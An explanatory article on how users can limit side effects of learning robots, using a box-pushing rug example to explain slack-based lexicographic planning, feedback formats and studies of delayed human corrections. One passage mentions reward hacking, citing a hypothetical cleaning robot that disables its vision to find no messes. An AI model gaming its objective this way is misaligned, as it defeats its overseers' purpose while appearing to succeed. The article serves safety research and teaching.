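# How users can limit the side effects of a learning robot: feedback, forbidden areas and changes to the environment

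## What a side effect is and how a user can help

In robotics, a side effect is an undesired effect of a robot's actions that its model of the task leaves out. A robot that pushes a box across a room may drag dirt over a rug. A self-driving car on the fastest route may hit a puddle at speed and soak a pedestrian. Both machines do their job well, but they harm something that nobody included in the job's description. Research papers usually call this a "negative side effect", or NSE. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists side effects first among five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. The remedies it outlines are for the designers of learning systems. But the people who live and work around a robot are often the ones who discover its side effects, and they can do a lot to limit them without changing its code.

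### How a sensible goal dirties a rug

Researchers usually describe such a robot with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choosing actions one step at a time. A state is the robot's description of its situation at one moment, given as a list of features such as its position, the type of floor under it and whether it is pushing the box. An action is something the robot can do in a state, such as moving one unit forward. A transition function gives the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function gives a number for each action in each state. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

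A policy is the rule that tells the robot which action to take in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. The robot looks for the policy with the highest value. For a policy π, the value of a state s is

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′),

that is, the reward R for the next action plus the value of each state s′ that may follow, weighted by its probability T. The discount factor γ makes distant rewards count for less. In a short task one can ignore it and simply add up the rewards.

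*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) uses a box-pushing room in its simulations. The example here is a smaller version with round numbers. The robot must push a box to a goal as quickly as possible, and each step has a reward of −1. The straight route takes 10 steps, two of which cross the middle of a rug. The rug is two units long in the direction of travel and three units across, so it covers 6 units of floor. To go round it, the robot has to push the box two units to the side and later two units back, for a total of 14 steps.

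In the robot's model the straight route is worth −10 and the detour −14, so the robot crosses the rug. This is its task policy, the policy that is best for the assigned task alone ("primary policy" in the papers). The model lacks a penalty function, which gives a number for how bad the side effect of each action in each state is. Suppose each step over the rug carries a penalty of 5. Saisubramanian and colleagues use this value for mild damage in their experiments, and 10 for severe damage. The straight route then has a total penalty of 10 and the detour has none. The robot has no access to these numbers. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), the robot therefore starts from the assumption that none of its actions has a side effect.

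Saisubramanian and colleagues keep the two figures for each route separate, because the time spent pushing a box and the cost of cleaning a rug come in different units. Adding them would give 20 for the straight route and 14 for the detour, which makes the detour look better, but the sum treats one step of delay as equal to one point of dirt. They instead let the user say how much delay the robot may accept, and they call this allowance slack.

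A robot that planned better would still damage the rug; it would only find the straight route sooner. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) includes in its definition of side effects that they would still occur if an oracle gave the robot the best possible policy for its reward function. Amodei and colleagues write that a goal covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to the others, and the robot may then cause a major disruption for a tiny advantage. Here the advantage is four steps, but the robot would do the same to save a fraction of a second.

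Side effects differ from reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the letter of its goal but defeats the purpose. The imaginary cleaning robot of Amodei and colleagues might do this by disabling its own vision so that it finds no messes. In the rug room, by contrast, the box does arrive. A side effect also does not prove that the robot has the wrong goal. In Boston, self-driving cars stopped for seagulls that stood in the street and would not move, because the cars were programmed not to run into obstacles. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) points out that any passenger would want that rule. The programming lacked only the information that edging forward startles the birds, which developers later added.

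The 2022 paper defines a side effect formally with a function N(ζ, E), the probability that the side effect occurs when the robot follows trajectory ζ in environment E. In the rug room, N is 1 for every trajectory that takes the box over the rug and 0 for the 14-step detour. In the simplest case, the trajectory is a single state and action, and the damage appears as soon as the robot acts. Most of the methods that learn from feedback handle only this case, and Anand and Saisubramanian limit their definition to it by describing side effects as "immediate, undesired, unmodeled effects". That definition excludes a bare track that appears in a lawn only after many passes over the same strip, because no single pass causes it.

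### Why designers cannot list side effects in advance

A designer who worries about the rug can add a penalty to protect it before the robot ships, but penalising every possible disruption individually may not be feasible. Amodei and colleagues give the examples of a vase in the robot's path, electrical sockets it might short out and walls it might damage. *Social Impact*, a section of the artificial intelligence textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, describes a delivery robot that should not spill coffee on the carpet or run over cats, but may be unable to avoid running over ants outdoors. The designer would have to anticipate the coffee and the cats, and decide that the ants need no penalty.

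The 2020 survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues gives three reasons why designers lack this knowledge about side effects when they build a robot. Side effects are hard to identify beforehand, robots end up in places unlike those where they were tested, and many side effects violate preferences, which differ between people and cultures. For example, the owner of an heirloom carpet would set a higher penalty for dirt than the owner of a washable mat.

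Waymo, the driverless taxi company, ran into the second of these difficulties in 2024. To help avoid low-speed collisions, it had programmed its cars to honk when another car reversed too close to them. Between trips, the cars waited in a rented lot beside a San Francisco apartment building, where they honked at one another through the night. Neighbours said the honking peaked at around 4 a.m. CBS News' *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors* quotes the company as saying that the feature worked well in the city but that it "didn't quite anticipate" so much honking in its own parking lots. Residents had put up with the noise for two weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024). Waymo then changed the software.

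Other fixes take much longer. The 2020 survey describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house. iRobot, which makes the Roomba, tried pressure and odour sensors, which failed. It then trained an image-recognition system on photographs of real faeces and Play-Doh imitations, as Apartment Therapy's *Good News* recounts, and included the system in a new model in 2021. Owners of older models can get much the same protection by checking the floor before each run.

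The European safety protocol for robotic lawn mowers contains no hedgehog test, so Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2023) designed one in *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs*. They drove 19 models at the bodies of hedgehogs that had died in rehabilitation centres. Some models caused injuries and others did not, and in all but one trial the mower had to touch the animal before detecting it. None of the technical features they examined predicted injury, though the data were limited, typically to one hedgehog per model. A buyer therefore cannot judge the risk from a specification sheet, but an owner can reduce it by keeping the mower off the lawn after sunset, when hedgehogs are active.

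These anecdotes and one careful experiment are not enough to estimate how common side effects are. The team behind the 2020 survey started a public repository of real cases because researchers were testing their methods almost entirely in toy worlds, such as the rug room. Oregon State University hosts a page where anyone can report a new case, and the team reviews each entry before adding it.

Some researchers do without the list and instead lower the robot's reward whenever the world differs from a baseline, such as the state that would have followed if the robot had done nothing. This penalty measures how large a change is, not whether it is good or bad. In an example by Lindner and colleagues, a chemical plant that is penalized for each kilogram of waste scores better by producing a little toxic waste than a lot of harmless oxygen. The system needs some human notion of value to tell the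 two apart.

### Which side effects a user can deal with

The 2020 survey classifies side effects by seven properties. The table gives an example of each.

| Property | Possible values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | From mild to safety-critical | A splash from a puddle annoys a pedestrian; a car that misses a construction worker's hand signals endangers a life. |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Fresh paint covers marks on a wall; nothing restores a broken vase. |
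| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | A detour spares the rug; in a room with wall-to-wall carpet no route does. |
| Frequency | Common or rare | The box-pushing robot often does damage where rugs cover most of the floor, and seldom in a house with one small rug. |
| Stochasticity | Deterministic or probabilistic | Pushing the box over the rug always leaves dirt; a robot that slips scratches the wall only some of the time. |
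| Observability | Full, partial or none | A robot's camera may register a scratch on the wall, or the robot may have no sensor that could. |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or not | Dirt on the rug does not stop the delivery; a shelf that falls across the route does. |

A side effect is avoidable if some policy completes the task and has N = 0 on every trajectory it can produce. Whether a side effect is avoidable therefore depends on what the robot can do as well as on its environment. The survey calls splashing unavoidable when every road to the destination has puddles. In the 2022 paper's driving simulation, the car can slow down, so every splash is avoidable.

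A robot can observe a scratch without any sign that the scratch is bad. If a person supplies that judgement, the robot may only need to observe the conditions that cause the damage. In the rug room, that condition is the floor type. If the robot's state includes its position and the box but not the floor type, it has no general feature that separates the two rug steps from the other eight, so what it learns about this rug will not carry over to the next one.

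The tools for users suit side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical. Saisubramanian and colleagues also assume that the damage is deterministic and does not stop the robot from finishing its task. The damage cannot be too severe because their robot puts the task first and reduces damage only as far as the user's allowance for delay permits. This is reasonable when the robot might damage a rug, but not when it might injure a construction worker. The usual response to a safety-critical failure is to suspend the system, redesign its model and test it extensively before returning it to service, and coaching by the owner cannot replace this. The 2020 survey conjectures that many side effects lie in between, needing attention but not justifying a recall. Nobody has counted how many do, but the honking cars and the smeared floor are two examples.

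A user can help prevent moderate damage like this in three ways. The user can give feedback by approving, correcting or demonstrating actions, and the robot learns a penalty function from this feedback to use in planning. The user can also forbid the robot from entering an area, such as the rug, or from taking a particular action. If the surroundings are easier to change than the robot, the user can shape the environment, for instance by rolling up the rug so that the 10-step route does no harm.

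## Deciding how much task performance to give up

Before using any of these tools, the user has to decide how much more time or other resources the task may take. Going round the rug takes 14 steps instead of 10, and many users would accept that. Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest that the user might prefer some dirt on the rug if the detour took ten times as long as the straight route. The robot cannot work out the right limit from its own model because the limit depends on how much the user minds the damage.

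### Task first, side effects second

One way to model this decision is with a lexicographic Markov decision process. It keeps the states, actions and transition function of the robot's original model but has two reward functions, one for the task and one for the penalty, so each policy π has a task value V₁ and a penalty value V₂. The robot compares policies by V₁ and uses V₂ only to break ties. This is lexicographic, or dictionary, order, in which the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same.

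In this strict form the order does nothing for the rug. As *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) puts it, a lexicographic objective assumes that an infinitesimal gain in the first objective is preferable to a large gain in the second. The robot would dirty any rug to save a single step. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, loosened the order by adding slack. They were planning routes for a car that can drive itself on main roads only, and they let it spend ten extra seconds of expected travel time to reach such roads. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, then applied the idea to side effects. The robot now looks for the policy with the smallest expected penalty among those that satisfy

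V₁\*(s₀) − V₁^π(s₀) ≤ δ,

where s₀ is the starting state, V₁\* is the value of the task policy and δ is the slack.

In the rug room, V₁\*(s₀) is −10. A slack of 4 allows the detour. A slack of 3 does not help, because a route that moves the box only one unit to the side still crosses the edge of the rug. The trade-off is more gradual elsewhere. In the driving simulation of Saisubramanian and colleagues, a move has a reward of −1 at high speed and −2 at low speed, so slowing down for a puddle uses one unit of slack. Suppose the only road has three puddles, one of them with a pedestrian beside it. With a slack of 1, the car slows down for the puddle beside the pedestrian, because that splash carries a penalty of 10 and the others 5 each.

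A planner chooses one action at a time, so it needs some way to turn a limit on the whole route into a limit on each action. Wray and colleagues do this by removing actions before the robot considers side effects at all. Let Q₁(s, a) be the task value of taking action a in state s and then doing what is best for the task. The actions left for the second objective are

A₂(s) = { a : max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ η }, with η = (1 − γ)δ.

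An action remains available if it is at most η worse for the task than the best action in that state. Setting η = (1 − γ)δ keeps the total discounted loss within δ even if the robot loses η at every step, because the discounted losses then add up to η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ) = δ.

This guarantee can rule out a detour that the user meant to allow. With γ = 0.95, the discount factor in the side-effect experiments, a slack of 4 lets each action lose at most 0.2. Pushing the box one unit sideways wastes two steps, one out and one back, which lose more than 1 even after discounting. The rule therefore forbids the first move of the detour, although the whole detour would stay within the slack.

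Wray and colleagues say that the bound can be relaxed in practice. But in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (2022), Miura, Wray and Zilberstein write that such local limits overconstrain the robot and can make the resulting policy arbitrarily worse than the best one. They apply the slack to the whole route instead. Their method first finds the lowest possible task cost, then the lowest penalty among all policies whose task cost is at most δ higher.

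The best policy under a whole-route limit may include random choices. If the rug's owner allows a slack of 2, the robot can take the detour in half of its runs, chosen at random. It then averages 12 steps and a penalty of 5, instead of 10 steps and a penalty of 10. The slack limits only the average delay, so a single run can exceed it. An owner who wants the same behaviour every time can require a policy without random choices, but this gives up some of the benefit, and finding the best such policy is computationally hard (NP-hard) in general.

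### Computing the slack

The user does not have to guess the number. Saisubramanian and colleagues give an algorithm for the smallest slack that avoids the side effect altogether:

1. Solve the task while ignoring side effects, and note the value from the start. In the rug room this is −10.
2. Disable every action that has a side effect, which here means every push over the rug.
3. Solve the task again with the remaining actions. The value is now −14.
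4. Take the absolute difference, 14 − 10 = 4.

The loss in performance is measured in the task's own units, so an owner can judge whether a clean rug is worth four extra steps without first assigning a numerical penalty to dirt.

The minimum slack is 4. This is enough because the route found in the third step does no damage and is exactly 4 steps longer than the task policy's route. Any harmless route shorter than 14 steps would use only actions left after the second step, so the third step would have found it. The proof requires an exact solution both times. With an approximate planner the number may be wrong, though the robot can still reduce the penalty within whatever slack it has.

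In a room with wall-to-wall carpet, the second step removes every route to the goal. The algorithm then returns an infinite slack, meaning that no amount of extra time will produce a clean delivery. This value is unsuitable as a setting for the robot, because with unlimited slack it could leave the box where it is, which dirties nothing. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that a very high slack can keep the robot from completing its task. The user therefore has to choose a finite limit, as they do when a clean route exists but takes longer than they will accept.

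In simulations with unavoidable damage, the same researchers set the slack at 15% of the expected task cost, because the slack their algorithm found for avoidable damage was typically within 15%. That is a reasonable starting point for rooms like theirs, which were 15-by-15 grids, but not a general rule. In the small rug room, it would allow one and a half extra steps, and the detour needs four. In the carpeted room, no amount of slack solves the problem. The robot can prefer surfaces where the dirt is mild to those where it is severe, but Saisubramanian and colleagues concede that a new policy may not reduce unavoidable damage by much.

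The researchers also tested what happens when the user grants only part of the slack the algorithm computes. In five box-pushing rooms and five driving maps, all with avoidable damage, they varied the slack from 40% to 100% of the computed amount. The robots had already learned the penalties from either 7,000 feedback queries or 100 episodes of exploration. Averaged over 100 runs, the penalty tended to fall as the slack grew, while task performance hardly changed. This is good evidence that users lose little by granting the full slack in these simulations, but the same algorithm could return a much larger slack in a narrow hallway with a long rug.

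### Adding the two objectives together

The common alternative to an ordering is a weighted sum, in which the robot minimises the task cost plus w times the penalty. The user or designer picks the weight w. The table compares the two approaches in the rug room.

| Setting | Crossing the rug | Going round it | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack of 3 | 10 steps, penalty 10 | 14 steps, over the limit of 13 | Crosses |
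| Slack of 4 | 10 steps, penalty 10 | 14 steps, penalty 0 | Goes round |
| Weight of 1 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 14 | Goes round |
| Weight of 0.3 | 10 + 3 = 13 | 14 | Crosses |

The robot changes its route at a weight of 0.4. To find that weight, the user would have to know how many steps of delay one point of dirt is worth, which depends on the scale of the penalties. If the penalty for each step over the rug were 2.5 instead of 5, the robot would change its route at a weight of 0.8, but the slack would still be 4.

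A weight also sets no limit on the total delay. At a weight of 1, the robot would accept up to 10 extra steps to spare this rug, and up to 20 to spare two like it. Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues (2026) use a weighted sum in the journal version of *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, with both weights set to 1. In a simulated city where the robot could not avoid damaging some grass, the average cost of reaching the goal was 36.1 for a robot that ignored side effects and 64.8, or 79% more, for one that had learned about them with their method. A robot with perfect knowledge of the penalties needed only 51.4, so part of the extra cost came from imperfect learning. In a task where the robot could prevent all damage by wrapping the box, the cost rose by 21%. The researchers judge that their method does not affect task performance substantially, but both increases would exceed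 a limit of 15% set by an owner.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also simulated a weighted method, which they modified because the original rests on assumptions that do not hold in their setting. They tried weights between 0.1 and 0.9 for the side effects and reported results for 0.8, which gave the best trade-off in training. The weighted robot did poorly with a learned model of the side effects, however much feedback the model was based on, while the slack method did well with the same kind of feedback. The weighted robot improved greatly when given a perfect model, and sometimes came close to the best possible result. The modification may account for some of the gap between the two methods.

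Wray and colleagues also give a theoretical argument against weights, proving that no choice of weights reproduces certain ordered policies. In their counterexample, the order of the objectives differs from state to state, and one pair of states requires a first weight of exactly 1/3 while another requires 2/3. This matters little in the rug room, where the task always comes first and any weight above 0.4 gives the same route as a slack of 4.

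A user could instead set a fixed limit, such as 14 steps. If somebody then moves a sofa and the shortest route grows to 15, no policy meets the limit and the robot is left without a plan. Slack counts from the best value the robot can achieve, and Miura and colleagues prove that under standard assumptions a solution exists whenever the task alone has one. They recommend slack where no clear budget exists beforehand, and accept that weights are convenient when the user knows the exact trade-off. (A user who rearranges the room sets two tolerances, one for the robot's extra task cost and one for the damage that remains.)

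### Where the slack method fails

A robot allowed some slack in task performance will use all of it for even a tiny reduction in side effects. In an example from Saisubramanian and colleagues, a robot can avoid every side effect with a slack of 50% of the task's value. At 25%, the expected penalty is 3, less than the penalty for a single step over the rug. Many users would stop there, but the algorithm returns 50% because it computes only the slack that brings the penalty to zero. The method does break ties in favour of the task, so slack that brings no reduction goes unused. To avoid giving up too much performance for a small gain, a user can have the robot compute its plan at several slack values and pick the point after which the penalty barely falls.

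The algorithm also needs information about which actions have side effects, but a newly delivered robot assumes that none do. On the first day, the algorithm would therefore disable nothing and return a slack of 0. The robot has to learn the penalties first, usually from people's feedback, and any errors carry over into the slack. If it wrongly learns that the bare floor beside the rug is also off limits, the computed detour will be longer than necessary, and the owner may reject it. The feedback can also conflict with the slack. For example, a person may demonstrate a 16-step route round the rug that a slack of 4 forbids.

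All of this applies only to robots that plan with a model of their task. The tools for robots that learn by trial and error are less mature. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an existing method for such robots that uses slack, but the slack must be very small, which in effect restores the strict order of objectives.

The task should not come first when side effects are dangerous. If keeping clear of a person takes five extra steps and the slack is 4, a robot that puts the task first will not keep clear. The formulation works just as well with safety as the first objective. In an example from *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, the best policy gives up a high reward on one side to go to the safer side. If safety strictly comes first, however, the robot would give up any amount of task performance for the smallest reduction in risk.

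The order of objectives can also depend on the situation. Wray and colleagues' car prioritizes travel time while the driver is alert and reducing fatigue when the driver is tired. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) extends this to robots that meet several contexts during their work, each with its own order of objectives. A household robot could then put the task first near the rug, with a slack of 4, and safety first whenever a child is in the room.

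## Giving the robot feedback

The slack method needs a penalty for every action that does damage, but a newly delivered robot has no such penalties. People can supply the missing information by telling or showing the robot what they object to. They do not have to cover every state, because the robot generalises from their answers. However, the robot can misinterpret their answers, because each feedback format relies on assumptions about what an answer means.

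### From judgements to a new route

Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a procedure with three steps:

1. The robot collects judgements about its actions. Each judgement becomes a training example that consists of a state, an action and a penalty.
2. The robot trains a model on these examples to predict the penalty in states nobody has judged.
3. The robot plans again, putting the task first and the predicted penalty second, within the slack.

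Their model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. In the box-pushing rooms, it used only two features of the state: whether the robot was pushing the box, and the type of floor. Once the model has learned that pushing a box over a rug carries a penalty of 5, it predicts the same penalty for the rest of that rug and for a rug in the next room. In the rug room, a robot with a slack of 4 would then go around the rug.

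Feedback doesn't change the reward for the task. Mistaken feedback can therefore cause a pointless detour, but it cannot change where the box has to go, and the slack limits the delay.

The procedure works only if people can trace the damage to single actions, so it does not help with the bare track that a mower wears into a lawn. Saisubramanian and colleagues say that their method can handle a penalty for a whole trajectory only if that penalty can be split into penalties for the separate steps.

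### What the robot infers from each format

The researchers treat exact penalties as an ideal case. The robot picks a state and an action at random, and the person replies with a number, such as 5 for pushing the box onto the rug. The robot doesn't have to interpret the answer, but few people could give consistent numbers for actions picked at random.

Approval requires less of the person, who only accepts or rejects an action that the robot again proposes in a state. An accepted action gets a penalty of 0, and a rejected one gets a fixed penalty, which the 2022 paper sets to 10, the highest in the problem. The robot therefore treats mild damage as severe if the person rejects every action with a side effect, and as harmless if the person rejects only severe damage. Isolated actions can also be hard to judge. For example, a push to the left looks pointless to someone who does not know that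 it begins a detour. Anand and Saisubramanian add a version in which the person also says whether a rejected action does mild or severe damage, and the robot assigns a penalty of 5 or 10 accordingly.

To give corrections, the person watches the robot follow its task policy, stops it before an unacceptable action and names or shows a better one. If every action does some damage, the person chooses the least harmful. The robot assumes that all other actions in that state are unacceptable, and that every action the person didn't stop was acceptable. The first assumption can be wrong because there are usually several acceptable ways to do something, such as going around a rug. The second can be wrong because the person may not have been watching.

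In ranking, the robot offers two actions and the person picks the safer one. The robot marks the chosen action as acceptable and the other as unacceptable, even if both are harmless or both do damage. In those cases the person has to pick at random, and one of the two labels will be wrong.

With demonstrations, the person does not have to supervise the robot. The person performs the whole task, and the robot compares each step with what its task policy would have done in the same state. Where they differ, the robot assumes that its own action does damage, but it does not copy the person's route. People's choices can also differ from the robot's for harmless reasons. If the demonstrator turns aside three steps before the rug, the robot concludes that pushing straight ahead on that stretch of bare floor is harmful. It learns nothing about places the demonstrator never visited.

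The table shows the labels that result from one opinion. The robot has pushed the box to the edge of the rug. The person thinks that pushing it forward would do mild damage, worth a penalty of 5, and that pushing it left or right would do none. A dash means that the robot gets no label.

| What the person does | Forward | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives exact penalties for all three actions | 5 | 0 | 0 |
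| Judges all three strictly | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Judges all three leniently | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Judges all three and states the severity | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrects the robot by pushing left | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Ranks left above forward | 10 | 0 | – |
| Has to rank left and right, and picks left | – | 0 | 10 |
| Demonstrates a detour to the left | 10 | – | – |

An exaggerated penalty for going forward does little harm here, because the robot should avoid the rug anyway. The false label for going right is worse because, if somebody later puts a chair on the left side, the robot may reject the only clean route left.

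### How the formats did in simulation

Saisubramanian and colleagues compared most of these formats in 2022, before there was much data on how people correct robots. They replaced people with an oracle, a program that always gives the right answer immediately. The tests used the same box-pushing rooms, driving maps and penalties as the slack experiments. The robot received up to 7,000 answers, and the researchers averaged the results over 100 trials. They compared each format with a robot that never asked for feedback and kept its task policy, and with a robot that knew every penalty from the start.

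Corrections needed the fewest answers because each one labels every action in a state that the robot passes through on its way to the goal. Exact penalties and strict approval both greatly reduced the damage after about 500 answers. They needed more answers because the robot chose its questions at random, and many of the questions probably concerned places where it would never push a box. However, random questions cover the whole room, not just the area around one route.

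Lenient approval did worse because the robot never learned about mild damage, and more answers could not change that. Learning from demonstrations often stalled as well. Demonstrations gave the robot too few examples of harmful actions, no information about states off the demonstrated route and no way to tell mild from severe damage. Sometimes the demonstrated route also took longer than the slack allowed. A robot with demonstrations still did less damage than one with no feedback.

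The ranking of feedback formats changed in box-pushing rooms where every route crossed some damaging surface. Strict approval did relatively worse there because the robot had to choose between kinds of damage. If a washable mat and an heirloom carpet both have a penalty of 10, the robot has no reason to prefer crossing the mat. Corrections kept their advantage even though they use the same fixed penalty, probably because the person names the least harmful action, which shows the robot which damage is worse. Demonstrations did about as well as the other formats in these rooms, perhaps because no format could bring the penalty close to zero.

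The robot can also learn without people by trying things out. The researchers let it take a random action 10%, 50% or 90% of the time and follow its task policy otherwise. It received the penalty after each action. All three settings worked about equally well within 100 runs. The robot mainly explored the area around its usual route, but that is where the damage it needs to avoid occurs. This method is impractical in an owner's home, because the robot would have to dirty the rug to learn that it should not. It can explore in a simulator instead, but then a designer has to program the penalties and may again leave out the one for the rug.

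### When the robot has no feature for the rug

All these results depend on the robot's state including the floor type. Saisubramanian and colleagues also tested a robot without this information, so that the model could use only whether the robot was pushing the box. This is realistic, since a robot does not need to know about floors to deliver boxes. The robot then learned less well from every format of feedback.

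The rug room shows why. Suppose a person gives the exact penalty for each of the ten pushes on the straight route: 5 for each of the two on the rug and 0 for each of the other eight. To the robot, all ten are the same action in the same kind of state, so the answers contradict each other. The model can do no better than predict the average, 1 per push. The straight route then has a predicted penalty of 10, and the detour, with its 14 pushes, has a predicted penalty of 14. The robot therefore crosses the rug, and a thousand more answers would only make it more certain that each push has a penalty of 1.

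In the driving test, the researchers let the model use only the car's speed. A car with this model learns that high speed is somewhat bad everywhere. It can use up its slack by driving slowly on a dry road and then splash a pedestrian.

A user can notice this failure by watching the robot. It keeps making the same mistake after many consistent answers, or it becomes cautious in places where nobody has complained. If the robot can display its predicted penalties, the user can compare those for the rug and the bare floor beside it. If the penalties are equal, the robot cannot tell the two apart. If they differ, the user can move the rug and check again. A robot that still avoids the old spot has learned to avoid a position rather than a floor type, and will need new feedback whenever the furniture is moved.

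In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) let the person teach the robot a missing feature directly when the features it knows cannot explain a correction. The person guides the robot from states where the feature is strong to states where it is weak, for instance from the middle of the rug to the bare floor. In tests with a robot arm and in a simulated user study, this method needed less data than learning from full demonstrations and generalised better.

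However, a robot that adds a feature after every puzzling correction accumulates too many and starts to find accidental patterns. In *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023), the robot therefore works out whether it lacks a feature or has one that fails in a new setting. A robot that recognises only red rugs, for instance, needs more examples of rugs rather than a second rug feature.

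Even with all the right features, a single correction is ambiguous. Pushing the box to the left takes it off the rug but also brings it closer to the wall and lengthens the route, so the robot has to guess which of these changes the person wanted. According to *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), earlier researchers reduced such errors by updating only the feature that had changed most. The paper's own method keeps the robot's motion fixed and lets the person move an object instead. If the person slides the rug out of the robot's path to show what would have been better, the rug's position is the only thing that changes, so it must be the reason the person prefers the new arrangement.

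Users can also give this feedback in words. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants typed corrections for a robot arm, and the robot used them to change which features it represented. By the end of each sequence of corrections, it had learned the intended reward. The test was easier than teaching a robot at home, because the researchers told participants which preference to convey, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and experts recorded the demonstrations. None of these methods helps if the robot's sensors can't detect the rug.

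### How people really correct robots

The oracle in the 2022 simulations always gave feedback without delay or error. Anand and Saisubramanian likewise assume that feedback is "immediate and accurate, when available". Several studies from 2025 and 2026 recorded how people's feedback differs from this assumption.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm that tried to put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could grab the arm at any time. Half had a poor robot, which would have succeeded on its own in 25% of attempts, and half had a good one, which would have succeeded in 75%. People failed to correct 11% of the poor robot's failures and 3% of the good robot's. They interrupted 2% of the poor robot's successful attempts and 10% of the good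 robot's. The researchers had expected the opposite, that people would trust the good robot too much. They suggest that people gave the poor robot the benefit of the doubt and held the good one to a higher standard.

This matters for any robot that treats silence as approval. By these rates, about a quarter of the attempts that people let pass with the poor robot were failures, compared with about one in a hundred with the good one. The paper gives these shares as 4% for the poor robot and 7% for the good one, which does not fit its other figures, so its advice to be more suspicious of silence with a good robot looks doubtful. The participants only had to watch, and they expected a bonus for every success, so an owner who is cooking dinner will probably miss more failures than they did.

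Occasional slips like these need not ruin the learning. If a person overlooks one rug crossing in nine, the average label for a push over the rug falls from 10 to about 9, still far above that for bare floor. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people often gave different ratings to behaviour of similar quality, yet a robot trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than one trained on simulated ratings. A slip does more harm when the robot has only two or three answers to learn from.

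Late feedback is more dangerous because it biases the labels in one direction. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) recorded how people reacted to the mistakes of a robot that made coffee. Nearly 98% of the errors drew some reaction, such as a smile, a remark or a helping hand, but it came after 19 seconds on average, and the delays varied widely. These reactions were mostly spontaneous, and Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) would class them as implicit feedback in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. A person who has agreed to supervise will be quicker, but even a short delay can teach the robot the opposite of what the person meant.

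Suppose the robot reaches the rug after four steps, crosses it in two, and the person stops it on the seventh step, when it is back on bare floor. Under the rule for corrections, the first six steps, including both on the rug, count as acceptable because the person did not object to them. The seventh step gets a penalty of 10. A model fitted to these steps predicts an average penalty of 2 for bare floor and 0 for the rug, so the robot has learned to prefer the rug.

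Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, measured how a simulated humanoid's performance changed when an expert was slow to step in. The expert was also simulated, because the humanoid was too hard for people to control. With equal amounts of data, the humanoid scored 4,165 when the expert stepped in promptly, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones. The researchers also had people supervise simulated cars. Some reacted too late, and others saw the car drift and waited to see whether it would recover.

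When people intervene too late, one remedy is to ask them afterwards how late they were, on a four-level scale from a minor mistake to a crash that has already happened. The robot then looks further back for the cause. On a simulated motorway, cars trained this way crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, against 85% for a standard method that imitates the person's interventions. The rate was 58% when reports of the delay were imprecise. The gains were smaller at a roundabout (24% against 36%) and at an intersection (40% against 45%). An owner who stops a robot too late can similarly tell it which action was the problem, if it accepts such comments.

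Late corrections have another drawback for robots that copy people. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) compared robots trained on corrections made before an error with robots trained on corrections made after it. It reports that the second group more often made recovery moves when nothing had gone wrong. In the rug room, such a robot would back away from a rug it has not touched. A robot that learns only penalties avoids this error because it does not imitate the correction.

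People also seem to react to a lack of progress over several steps rather than to a single bad action. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study with eight participants and three simulated tasks. The robot's actions just before an interruption were hardly worse than its actions at other times, but its progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. A robot should therefore not attribute an interruption entirely to its last action. The implications for side effects are less clear. A robot that drives straight across a rug is making good progress, so people who watch mainly for a stuck robot might not stop it.

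The same study contradicts the assumption that every action other than the correction is wrong. The robots eventually learned actions at least as good as the ones people had shown them in the same states. Often the robot and the person had found different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, interpret a correction more cautiously, as showing only that the person prefers the new behaviour to what the robot was about to do. In the rug room, the robot would then learn from a push to the left that left is better than forward, but it would learn nothing about right. Wang and Fitzgerald tested this interpretation on 876 corrections from 120 people. Comparing the corrected motion with the planned one helped most in working out the person's goal, while looking at the robot's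 behaviour before the interruption helped most in predicting when people would step in. A model that used both did well at both tasks, including with people whose data had not been used to train it.

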